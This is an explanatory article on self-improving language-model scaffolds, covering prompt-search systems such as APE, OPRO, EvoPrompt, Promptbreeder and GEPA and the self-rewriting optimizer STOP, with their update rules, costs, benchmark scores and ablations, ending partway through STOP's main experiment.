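# Self-improving agent scaffolds before the Darwin Gödel Machine

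## What a scaffold is and what it means for one to improve itself

A self-improving agent scaffold is a program, built around a language model, that rewrites parts of itself to score better at some task. The program gives the model a piece of the scaffold's current prompts or code to improve, tests the new version, and keeps or discards it. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and only the text and code around the model change.

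Between September 2023 and May 2025, several research groups built systems of this kind, ranging from early ones that rewrote short prompts to later ones that edited whole code repositories. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these systems used, such as PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the systems' absolute scores are out of date. Comparisons between scaffolds on the same model are still informative.

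### One model, three scaffolds

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much depends on the prompt. One of its questions asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. In the simplest version, the prompt contains a few solved examples that give only final answers, followed by the new question. In the paper's illustration, the model answers without showing any working and wrongly gives 27. When the examples include working, the model writes out its own (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gives the right answer. This second method is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it differs from the first only in the prompt.

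The third arrangement adds a program. A language model can pick each next word partly at random, so a program can ask it the same question many times and collect different lines of working. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 answers per question and had the program return the most common one. If three of five attempts at the apple question end in 9, one in 27 and one in 3, the program returns 9. The method assumes that different correct lines of working lead to the same number, while mistakes lead to different numbers.

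Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It got 17.9% right when it answered directly and 56.9% with chain-of-thought. On the same model, Wang and colleagues measured 56.5% for a single chain and 74.4% for the vote. The same weights therefore scored from 17.9% to 74.4%, depending on the prompt and on whether the model's answers were put to a vote. The vote takes 40 calls to the model for every question, and it works only where two answers can match exactly, so it suits numerical answers but not essays.

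How the program combines the answers also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried several formulas on PaLM's sampled answers. One weighted each sample by the probability that the model gave it, adjusted for length, and added up the weights behind each answer. It scored 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote. Replacing the sum with an average changed only one line of arithmetic, but accuracy fell by some 52 percentage points to 22.1%, well below a single chain, because an average ignores how many samples agree. People who write scaffolds by hand make dozens of choices like this one, often by guesswork, which is the argument for having a program search through them.

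Everything that changed in these examples belongs to the scaffold, the prompts and code around a language model that control how the model is called and how its outputs are used. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into the model's parameters and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. (An agent here is a model equipped to act towards a goal, for instance by running code or editing files. Some writers call the scaffold a harness.) An agent can then improve through new parameters or through a new scaffold. The systems described here change only the scaffold and use a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed.

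That restriction limits what "self-improvement" can mean. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that rewrites its own scaffolding, but states that this is not full recursive self-improvement because the underlying model does not change.

### Scoring a candidate

A program that searches for better scaffolds compares them using a utility function, which takes a candidate (a solution, a prompt or a whole agent) and returns a number. For maths problems, the number is usually the share of questions the candidate gets right.

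When a search selects scaffolds by score, the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose a program tries 30 scaffolds on the same 100 questions, and each would get exactly half right in the long run. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best will typically be near 60%, even though that scaffold is no better than the others. Researchers therefore use two separate sets of questions. The search uses the validation set to choose among candidates. The researchers then run the chosen candidate on the test set, which the search never used, to get the result they publish.

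### Two update rules

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, write down the difference between a system that improves its scaffold and one that also improves its way of improving. They call whatever an agent currently does to solve a task its policy. Chain-of-thought with a vote is one such policy, and in a hand-designed agent it stays the same however badly it scores. Most automated systems replace it step by step:

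policy(t+1) = I(policy(t), reward(t))

Here t counts the rounds, reward(t) is the score that the utility function gives the current policy, and I is the learning rule, which produces a new policy from the old one and its score. In a scaffold search, I might be a short program that prompts the model with the current code and its score to get one improved version. The policy can change greatly over many rounds, but I stays fixed, so if the procedure is poor in the first round, it is still poor in the hundredth.

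In the second rule, I has acquired a time index of its own:

policy(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(policy(t), I(t), reward(t), goal)

In each round, the learning rule now reads the policy, the score, a statement of the goal and its own code, and returns a new policy and a new version of itself. For example, it might replace "ask for one improved version" with "ask for five, test them all and keep the best", and the system would follow the new procedure from the next round on. A system that can rewrite its own learning rule is called self-referential.

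In the second equation, neither the goal nor the utility function behind the reward has a time index, so even here the target set by the designers stays fixed. The reward measures only the policy, with no separate score for the learning rule I. A system could therefore make its learning rule worse, and the damage would show only later, in the policies that rule produced. Only an experiment can establish whether a rewritten rule is better.

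Three questions serve to compare the systems. What may it rewrite? What stays fixed? And how does it accept a change?

### From proof to measurement

The idea of machines that improve themselves is much older than language models. In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good speculated that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a more capable successor. As Ren and colleagues point out, he offered no algorithm. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but by their account it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules by hand.

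*Gödel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) gave the strictest answer to the third question, which is to accept a rewrite only after proving that it is useful. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with one program that works on the machine's task, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. Its software also contains axioms, which are formal statements that describe the hardware, the initial code, the assumptions about the environment and the utility function. The utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

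The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that switching to the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In the theorem, "leaving the code alone" means letting the search continue, which might turn up a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. Schmidhuber derives his main result from this: every accepted change is globally optimal relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine can change almost everything except its hardware and a few storage areas reserved for the hardware.

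The machine's weakness is that it must forgo improvements it cannot prove are worthwhile. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some real improvements may have no proof. Others may have proofs that the machine cannot finish with its limited time and memory. But Schmidhuber gives cases where a proof might be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, and switching to it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the rewrite is worth making whatever its exact value.

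The effect of changing a language-model scaffold can seldom be proved in advance. Wei and colleagues gave the same chain-of-thought examples to PaLM models of different sizes. The largest model's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, while the score of the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters, fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. No one could have predicted the direction of these changes from the wording of the prompt alone. To prove it in advance, a machine would need axioms from which it could derive how billions of weights respond to a particular piece of text on unseen questions.

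Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even an extra tool that should help a coding agent, such as one for running tests, may work in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the agent's model was trained. They conclude that proving that a change will help is impossible in practice, so they test each modified agent on coding problems instead.

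Every system from Promptbreeder to the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a measured score where Schmidhuber used a proof. This makes self-modification feasible but gives up the guarantee. A proof would cover the machine's whole future, whereas a score covers a finite set of questions on a limited number of runs, and it varies by chance. A higher score also doesn't rule out a still better rewrite close at hand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system guided by results can get stuck in a local optimum, a version that no small change improves even though much better versions exist.

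### The recurring benchmarks

Since a score decides what survives, the choice of questions shapes what each system becomes good at. Seven benchmarks recur:

- GSM8K: grade-school maths word problems in English, most of which take several steps of arithmetic.
- MGSM: a selection of GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages.
- DROP: questions about a passage of text that require counting, sorting or adding up what it contains. The score, called F1, gives partial credit for partly correct answers.
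- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions across 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is of little help.
- ARC: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions that Wang and colleagues used, has the same abbreviation.
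- SWE-bench: real problem reports from Python software projects, which the agent has to resolve by editing the project's code. A human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, leaves out tasks that no agent could solve.

### The systems in order

The dates below are for first public release. Citations often give the year of a later conference version. For example, Zhang and colleagues list STOP under 2024.

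- September 2023: Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts along with the instructions for changing them.
- October 2023: STOP, a program for improving programs that its makers ran on its own code.
- August 2024: Meta Agent Search, in which an unchanging program uses a model to write new agents.
- October 2024: Gödel Agent, which edits its own code while that code is running.
- April 2025: SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which works on its own repository.
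- May 2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also edits its own repository and can branch from any earlier version it has kept.

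## Evolving prompts and the instructions that rewrite them: Promptbreeder

A prompt is the smallest part of a scaffold that a program can rewrite. Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, rewrites both prompts and the instruction the model follows to change them. Three systems from the same period, APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, left that instruction as their designers wrote it.

### Prompt search under a fixed instruction

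*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The program gives a model a few solved examples of a task, such as words paired with their plurals, and prompts it to propose an instruction that would have produced those answers. It collects many candidate instructions this way, tests them on a small random subset of the training questions, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more questions. In an optional step, the model rewords the best instructions without changing their meaning, and the program scores the new versions too.

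On 24 short language tasks, the instructions that APE chose scored 0.810 on average, against 0.749 for human-written ones, with the top and bottom quarters of results left out. The optional step improved the pool of candidates as a whole, but the best instruction in the pool tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) quoted Zhou and colleagues' remark that quality "seems to stabilize after three rounds", and designed Promptbreeder to get past that plateau.

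Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the model more information. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), builds a prompt that lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best. The prompt also includes three sample questions and a request for a new instruction that would score higher. OPRO makes this request eight times per step, scores the eight new instructions, updates the list and repeats, by default for 200 steps.

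On GSM8K, with Google's PaLM 2-L model answering the questions, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which scored 80.2% on the test set. The well-known hand-written prompt "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, and an empty prompt scored 34.0%.

The list of earlier attempts mattered. When Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 instructions at once, without that list, none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. Within its first six steps, the full loop found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. So the plateau in APE was not a general limit on repeated rewriting. In APE's extra step, the model rephrases an instruction while keeping its meaning, so each new version stays close to the old one.

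*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes its loop from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and breed new ones from the better scorers. It tests two versions. In the simpler one, the program picks two parent prompts, favouring high scorers, and a model merges them and then alters the result. In the other, called differential evolution, the model finds where two prompts differ, alters only those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. The model then mixes the result with one more prompt from the population, and the new prompt replaces that one if it scores higher. On seven text-classification datasets, with the small open model Alpaca-7b, differential evolution averaged 77.05%, against 71.07% for hand-written instructions and 73.80% for APE.

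EvoPrompt starts from hand-written prompts for the task, and it seems to need them. Yang and colleagues compared it with OPRO on GSM8K, starting from two generic instructions, and both versions of EvoPrompt made accuracy worse. They attribute this to the lack of sample questions in EvoPrompt's requests, which leaves the model with little information about the task.

All three systems follow the first of Yin and colleagues' two update rules, the one with a fixed learning rule.

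### Three levels of prompt

Promptbreeder works with prompts at three levels. A task-prompt, P, goes to the model together with a question. A mutation-prompt, M, is an instruction for changing a task-prompt. A hyper-mutation prompt, H, is an instruction for changing a mutation-prompt. To get a new task-prompt, the program joins M and P into one text and gives it to the model:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

It can get a new mutation-prompt in the same way, one level up:

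M′ = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign means writing one text after the other. The second equation makes Promptbreeder self-referential because it changes M, which is part of the rewriting procedure. H is the sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", which the system never rewrites.

The program evolves these prompts in bundles called units. Each unit usually holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model first receives the question with the first task-prompt and writes out its working. It then receives that working with the second task-prompt and gives its final answer. In the "few-shot" experiments, a unit also holds a few worked solutions that led to correct answers, which the model receives as examples. The "zero-shot" experiments leave these out.

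A GSM8K unit begins with a one-line problem description: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The designers also supply 56 mutation-prompts and 39 "thinking styles", which are general hints about how to approach a problem. The program draws one of each at random, such as the mutation-prompt "Make a variant of the prompt" and the thinking style "Let's think step by step". It puts both before the problem description, adds a label to mark where the altered instruction should go, and uses the model's continuation as the first task-prompt. It repeats the process to get the second.

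Fernando and colleagues list some prompts from this stage that look sensible, such as an instruction to convert the words into equations first, and others that look hopeless, such as "Do NOT use words to write your answer." Promptbreeder relies on scoring to separate the useful prompts from the useless ones.

Suppose the program now selects a unit whose task-prompt is still close to the problem description, and whose mutation-prompt begins "Say that instruction again in another way", followed by a ban on reusing the original words. The program joins the two, as in the first equation, and the model returns a paraphrase, perhaps "Generate the answer to a word problem and write it as a number."

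The program may instead change the mutation-prompt first. The model then receives H followed by M and returns a new mutation-prompt, perhaps one that asks for a paraphrase in simpler words. The program immediately applies it to the task-prompt and keeps it in the unit for later use. The program never scores a mutation-prompt directly, so a mutation-prompt survives only if the task-prompts in its unit do well.

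### The tournament and the operators

Promptbreeder selects units by binary tournament. It picks two units at random and compares their scores, each measured on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. It then copies the winner, changes the copy and replaces the loser with it. With a population of 50, one generation is 25 tournaments.

To change the copy, the program picks one of nine operators, each equally likely. They fall into five classes:

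- **Direct mutation** either applies the unit's mutation-prompt to its task-prompt or ignores both and starts afresh. For a fresh start, the model receives the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:", and the first hint becomes the new task-prompt.
- **Estimation of distribution** gives the model a list of existing task-prompts to continue. The list may hold the current population in random order, the population sorted by score, or those of the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population.
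- **Hypermutation** changes the mutation-prompt and then applies it. The first-order version uses H to revise the old mutation-prompt. The zero-order version discards the old one and writes a new one from the problem description and a random thinking style.
- **Lamarckian mutation** gives the model some working that reached a correct answer and asks what instruction led to it. The name refers to Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life.
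- **Crossover and context shuffling** exchange material. Crossover occasionally replaces a task-prompt with one from another unit, and context shuffling replaces worked solutions with new ones.

(The list contains ten procedures, but context shuffling applies only to units that carry worked solutions.)

The operator that sorts the population by score lists the prompts from worst to best but labels the list as running from best to worst. The model tended to imitate whatever came last, and Fernando and colleagues found that the contradiction made its suggestions more varied. They left the scores out of the lists because in early trials the model seemed not to understand them and copied existing entries. With OPRO, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that including the scores led to better instructions.

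A model that is repeatedly fed its own output can drift into nonsense or get stuck repeating itself. To keep the population varied, Promptbreeder can put random characters in front of a prompt or adjust scores so that similar prompts don't crowd out the rest. It also lets the search change the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is when it writes new prompts.

### What a run costs

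If the program scores all 50 units once per generation, each on 100 questions with two task-prompts per question, it makes 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 model calls per generation. This is consistent with the 1,000 to 2,000 scorings per run that Fernando and colleagues report, which they equate to 20 to 40 generations, or 50 scorings per generation. Elsewhere they give 20 to 30 generations as typical. A full run therefore takes roughly 200,000 to 400,000 calls. Nearly all of these calls answer training questions, since writing a new prompt takes only one or two.

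OPRO's search takes about the same number of model calls. Its GSM8K runs scored each instruction on 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 questions, so 200 steps of eight instructions come to about 420,000 calls. After the search, Promptbreeder's winning unit needs two calls per question, compared with 40 for the vote described earlier.

Each score is still imprecise. A unit whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between 72% and 88% on a batch of 100 questions, and an opponent whose true accuracy is three points higher will beat it only about 70% of the time. The tournament can tolerate such mistakes because it runs for hundreds of contests, but it can easily lose a small improvement.

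### Scores

Fernando and colleagues ran each search until the training scores levelled off, then evaluated the unit with the highest training score from the whole run on the test set. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent, and all results use PaLM 2-L. Plan-and-Solve+ is a hand-written prompt that tells the model to pick out the relevant quantities, make a plan and carry it out. The APE column uses a single prompt that APE had found for maths problems.

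| Benchmark | Promptbreeder | Plan-and-Solve+ | APE's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.9 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 99.7 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| SingleEq (maths) | 96.4 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| AddSub (maths) | 87.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 90.2 | 86.3 | 73.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 62.2 | 39.4 | 45.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 71.8 | 50.1 | 38.4 |
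| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 85.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 |

Promptbreeder scores highest in every row, but it had the advantage of tuning its prompts on training questions from each benchmark, whereas the methods in the other two columns each used one general prompt throughout. Part of the gap may also come from answers in the wrong format. APE's prompt scored 38.4% on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, so the model probably failed to give a clear yes or no. Adding worked solutions raised Promptbreeder's StrategyQA score to 80.2% but made no real difference on GSM8K (83.5%).

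The closest rival on GSM8K was OPRO, for which Yang and colleagues had reported 80.2%. Promptbreeder's lead of 3.7 points is more than chance alone would usually produce on a test set of 1,319 questions, but the two groups ran the model differently. Both tested APE's prompt, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", with PaLM 2-L on GSM8K. Fernando and colleagues measured 77.9%, and Yang and colleagues 58.8%. Because the two groups' results for the same prompt differ by 19 points, Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO can't be confidently credited to its search method.

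Promptbreeder also evolved prompts for ETHOS, a set of online comments to classify as hate speech or not. The hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scored 80%, and a pair of evolved prompts scored 89%. Both evolved prompts are long and easy to follow. The first lists what counts as hate speech, and the second gives steps for checking a comment: identify the target group, find the harmful language, then consider the context. The second also includes a warning that satire may not count.

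On the 24 language tasks from the APE paper, the few-shot version of Promptbreeder matched or beat APE's published results on 21, although the two systems used different models. It did much worse than few-shot APE on two of the other three, scoring 0% against 32% at naming what a group of things have in common, and 7% against 70% at rewriting sentences in a formal style.

### Which parts of the system helped

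For GSM8K, Fernando and colleagues counted how often each operator produced a unit that scored higher than its parent:

| Operator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Zero-order hypermutation | 42% |
| List of past best ancestors | 26% |
| First-order hypermutation | 23% |
| List sorted by score | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| List in random order | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

Promptbreeder presents the table as evidence that every operator matters, including the two that rewrite mutation-prompts. But the rates are hard to interpret because each score comes from a random batch of questions. Even an exact copy of a unit would beat the original a little under half the time if the program scored the two on separate batches. A rate of 42% therefore doesn't show that the operator usually improves a prompt, though it does suggest that this operator harms prompts less than the others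 do.

The operator that succeeded most often discards the old mutation-prompt and writes a new one from scratch. First-order hypermutation, which revises the existing mutation-prompt with M′ = LLM(H + M), succeeded about half as often.

The six best mutation-prompts at the end of a GSM8K run came largely from text that Promptbreeder's human designers had written. The most successful, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", produced a better task-prompt 24.13% of the time and differs from H only in the spelling of one word. Another, at 16.2%, asks for an explanation of the instruction as if to a child and nearly repeats one of the 56 mutation-prompts supplied at the start. Two requests to simplify the instruction, at 17.8% and 10%, were the only clearly new wordings. The other two, "100 hints" at 4.3% and "A list of 100 hints" at 3.4%, were fragments of the text that one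 of the operators uses.

Fernando and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one component at a time and comparing the result with the full system. These used a smaller population of 10 units and 200 scorings per run. On the maths benchmarks, removing a self-referential component lowered performance in nearly every case. The most valuable component was the first step, in which the model uses thinking styles to rewrite the problem description into varied task-prompts.

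Choosing the starting mutation-prompts at random was the only component that did harm, and only on GSM8K. The search there went better when every unit started with "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" instead of a prompt drawn at random from the 56. That prompt also had the highest success rate.

The ETHOS experiment made the task harder by replacing the problem description with "Solve the Problem", which gives no hint that the task is about hate speech. The full system still reached 81.6%. Removing Lamarckian mutation lowered this to 64.6%, the largest drop from removing any operator. Lamarckian mutation had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, but on ETHOS the correct working it uses was one of the few sources of information about the task. An operator's success rate is thus a poor guide to how much the search depends on it.

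A further set of runs removed three components together: the varied starting task-prompts, the random starting mutation-prompts, and the rewriting of mutation-prompts during the run. The score fell from the full system's 81.6% to 68.7%. Restoring the rewriting of mutation-prompts raised it to 70.4%, and restoring the random starting mutation-prompts as well raised it to 73.7%. The varied starting task-prompts added the remaining 7.9 points. On these figures, rewriting mutation-prompts, which sets Promptbreeder apart from OPRO and EvoPrompt, added 1.7 points, far less than the varied starting task-prompts. However, the order in which components are restored can affect such figures, and the paper does not report how much they vary between repeated runs.

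### The winning prompt "SOLUTION"

The first task-prompt that scored 83.9% on GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second was blank. Fernando and colleagues call the first prompt "unintuitively simple" and take it as evidence that finding good prompts needs automatic search.

The prompt probably works because of the kind of text the model learned from. This version of PaLM 2-L had no extra training in following instructions, so it continued whatever text it received. In textbooks and on websites, the heading "Solution" often comes just before a worked answer, so the model would tend to write one, even though the prompt gives no advice about solving the problem.

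Other winning prompts make even less sense as advice. For AddSub, the second task-prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." For CommonsenseQA, the designers' problem description wrongly called the questions maths problems, and the evolved prompts kept the mistake but still scored 85.4%. In the few-shot runs, performance came mostly from the worked solutions, and the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. For example, one SVAMP unit had a pair of dates as its first prompt.

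Yang and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the same model's accuracy. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on GSM8K, and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. A search that tests hundreds of wordings will find the ones that happen to work well with the model, regardless of their meaning.

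OPRO's prompts often scored 5 to 20 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions, so some of the apparent gain was overfitting. But the "deep breath" prompt, which OPRO found using GSM8K, also helped PaLM 2-L on two other maths benchmarks. The model scored 95.3% on MultiArith and 54.3% on AQuA with this prompt, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% with "Let's think step by step".

A change of model is a harder test. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports that when OPRO was run on Meta's LLaMa-2 models, the search settled on the odd phrase "The correlation is present" for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions. On GSM8K, this phrase scored 29.81% with the smaller model, higher than the 24.26% for the hand-written prompt "Let's think step by step". With the larger model it scored 27.98%, far below the hand-written prompt's 39.35%. A user who changes models therefore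 has to test an evolved prompt again, and may have to repeat the search.

### What Promptbreeder cannot change

Promptbreeder can rewrite its task-prompts and mutation-prompts and adjust the temperature used to write them. The rest of the program stays fixed, including the hyper-mutation prompt H, the operators, the tournament and the scoring. Fernando and colleagues point out that the system evolves new ways of producing prompts but not of judging them.

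The order of calls never changes, which is the limit the Promptbreeder paper stresses most. Every question goes through the first task-prompt and then the second, whatever the model writes in between. The search could evolve a second prompt that tells the model to check its working, but not a scaffold that runs the check only when two attempts disagree, or one that asks five times and takes a vote. Those changes would have to be made in the program, and Promptbreeder edits only the text of the prompts. For future work, the paper suggests prompts that apply only under certain conditions.

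### A later optimizer: GEPA

Later work on prompt search has concentrated on giving the model better information about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a score leaves out most of this information. For example, a program that fails to compile scores 0, but the compiler's error message gives the reason. GEPA therefore shows the model the current prompt, the reasoning and any tool use from each attempt, the score, and any written feedback from the scoring process. The model uses this material to work out what caused the failure and propose a new prompt.

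In a system with several prompts, GEPA revises one prompt at a time, in rotation. It first tests each revision on a small batch of questions. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new version to its pool of candidates and tests it on a larger validation set.

GEPA also differs in keeping candidates that do best on at least one question, because a search that always revises the candidate with the best average can get stuck. Suppose candidate A alone solves questions 1, 2 and 3, while candidate B alone solves question 4. A search by average would drop B. GEPA keeps both, so later versions can still build on whatever B's prompt gets right, but it picks A for revision three times as often.

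The resulting prompts are quite different from "SOLUTION". One is for writing search queries for questions that need several documents to answer. It began as a single line that named the inputs and the output. The final version included an explanation that the first search often covers only one part of the question, an instruction to look for what was still missing, and examples.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GEPA improved aggregate benchmark results by 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. On six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, it beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%.

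GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, each a single attempt at a task and its scoring. GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, or about 700. Promptbreeder needed 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers per run, though on different tasks and with a much older model.

GEPA gets these results without Promptbreeder's second level. Its designers wrote the instruction that asks the model to reflect on a failure, and the search does not revise it. Agrawal and colleagues list the control flow, the code that decides which prompt runs when, as part of the system they are improving, but GEPA changes only the prompts.

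## A program that improves programs, applied to itself: STOP

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, rewrites both its prompts and the program that sends them to the model, whereas Promptbreeder could change only the wording of its prompts. Zelikman and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research and Stanford University, wrote a short Python program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on its own source code. They repeated this for a fixed number of rounds, each time running the latest version on itself.

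### Scoring an improver

In STOP, an improver is a program I that takes a utility function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The goal is for the new solution to score much higher than the old one. In the experiments, every solution is Python code. The improver receives the utility function both as a function it can call to score a candidate and as text, usually the function's source code, that it can paste into a prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with a plain English description, the model proposed non-trivial improvements less often.

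An improver is also a piece of Python code, so it can work on itself as long as there is a utility function for improvers. STOP's is the meta-utility, written û. It runs the improver on a set D of tasks, each consisting of a utility function and a starting solution, and averages the scores of the results:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

Suppose D holds five tasks, and the improver returns programs that score 60%, 64%, 58%, 70% and 63%. Its meta-utility is then 63%.

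Each round applies the current improver to itself:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

I(t−1) appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the program that makes improvements and then as the solution it tries to improve. In Yin and colleagues' terms, the policy and the learning rule are the same program.

STOP can rewrite everything in the improver, including its prompt, the way it uses the model and the line that selects the best candidate. The model, the meta-utility, the limits on model calls and the short loop that runs the rounds stay fixed. That loop adopts whatever the current improver returns, without checking that it is better than its predecessor. A bad rewrite can therefore damage STOP's selection rule, whereas Promptbreeder's search could not change its own tournament.

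### One round, step by step

The researchers wrote the first improver, I(0), by hand. This seed improver is about 20 lines long. It composes one message that contains the current solution, the source code of the utility function and a request for a better version. The message also includes encouragement to be creative and the instruction "Your primary improvement must be novel and non-trivial." The program requests several answers at once, extracts the code from each, scores them all and returns the best. It does not compare them with the original solution, so it returns a worse solution if every new version is worse.

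In the first round, the solution is the seed improver's own code and the utility function is the meta-utility. With the settings printed in the paper's appendix, the round goes as follows:

1. The seed improver sends GPT-4 a message with its own source code and a description of the meta-utility, and requests six answers.
2. GPT-4 writes six new improvers.
3. The meta-utility runs each new improver five times on a practice task, from the same simple starting program each time. In each run, the new improver prompts GPT-4 to write better programs for the practice task, and returns one of them.
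4. The meta-utility scores the five returned programs and averages the results.
5. The seed improver returns the new improver with the highest average, which becomes I(1).

The message in step 1 does not include the practice task. The description of the meta-utility refers to the task's utility function and starting program only by name, and the improver's code has placeholders for them. GPT-4 therefore can't tailor the improver to that task. But the choice in step 5 depends on the task, so over several rounds the search can still favour improvers that happen to suit it.

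### Model calls in one round

The appendix also limits how often an improver may call the model. It may send six requests and receive up to six answers to each, which makes 36 programs. It may call its utility function 37 times, enough to score each of those programs and the original. When an improver works on itself, each of the 37 scorings runs a candidate five times, and each run may use six requests:

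37 × 5 × 6 = 1,110 requests

The improver's own six requests bring the maximum for a round to 1,116. With six answers to each request, GPT-4 would write 6,696 programs.

The first round needs far fewer requests, because the seed improver uses only one of the six it is permitted. Scoring its six candidates takes at most 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 more, for a maximum of 181.

Zelikman and colleagues used about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round. That is more than the printed maximum number of requests, so they probably either counted each answer as a call or raised the limits, which are adjustable.

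At that rate, three rounds take about 9,000 calls, compared with 200,000 to 400,000 for a run of Promptbreeder. Promptbreeder calls the model for every training question, whereas STOP scores a program for the practice task by running it. But each of STOP's calls produces a whole program.

Raising the limit on an improver's requests from six to twelve almost quadruples the maximum number of requests in a round, to 4,392. Each candidate can make twice as many requests when it runs, and under the paper's default rule, an improver may score roughly twice as many candidates.

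### The main experiment

The practice task was a problem called learning parity with noise. Zelikman and colleagues chose it because it is difficult, quick to score and not very well known, so fewer solutions to it are available online.

Each instance of the problem has a secret subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the second, fifth and ninth, the string 0100100010 has three ones there, so its label is 1. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to predict the correct labels of 20 new strings, where guessing would score 50%.

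Gaussian elimination, a standard method from linear algebra, would find the subset if all the labels were correct. Computer scientists conjecture that wrong labels make the problem intractable for long strings. But ten positions have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all and keep the one that fits the most labels. A short program could therefore score very high if it ran within the time limit.

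The search used 20 instances of the problem. Since GPT-4's output varies between requests, the set D contained five identical copies of the task, which is why step 3 runs each improver five times. The researchers tested the improvers on 50 new instances and repeated the procedure five times with GPT-4. The seed improver scored 61% on average, and the average rose over the first three rounds.

For comparison, they ran two methods without self-improvement, ten times each. The chain-of-thought baseline requests a single improved program and returns it without scoring it. It reached 57.7% when the program ran without an error and 49.6% with errors included, so about one attempt in seven failed if an error counts as zero. The greedy loop, which reached 64.2%, requests as many versions as it is allowed, keeps the best and repeats from there until it has used up its allowance.

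The seed improver leaves most of its allowance unused. The simple, hand-written greedy loop uses all of it and scores 64.2%, about three points more than the seed. An improver produced by STOP has to beat that score before its gain is evidence that it searches better, and not just longer.

Although the average rose, an individual run could get worse from one round to the next. One cause is chance, since both the improvers and their scores depend on GPT-4's random output. Another is that STOP selects an improver for its results on parity programs and then uses it to rewrite an improver, which is a different kind of program. A strategy that works on a few lines of arithmetic may do badly on longer code with prompts inside it. Each round also starts from the improver the last round produced, so a bad rewrite can lead to further decline.

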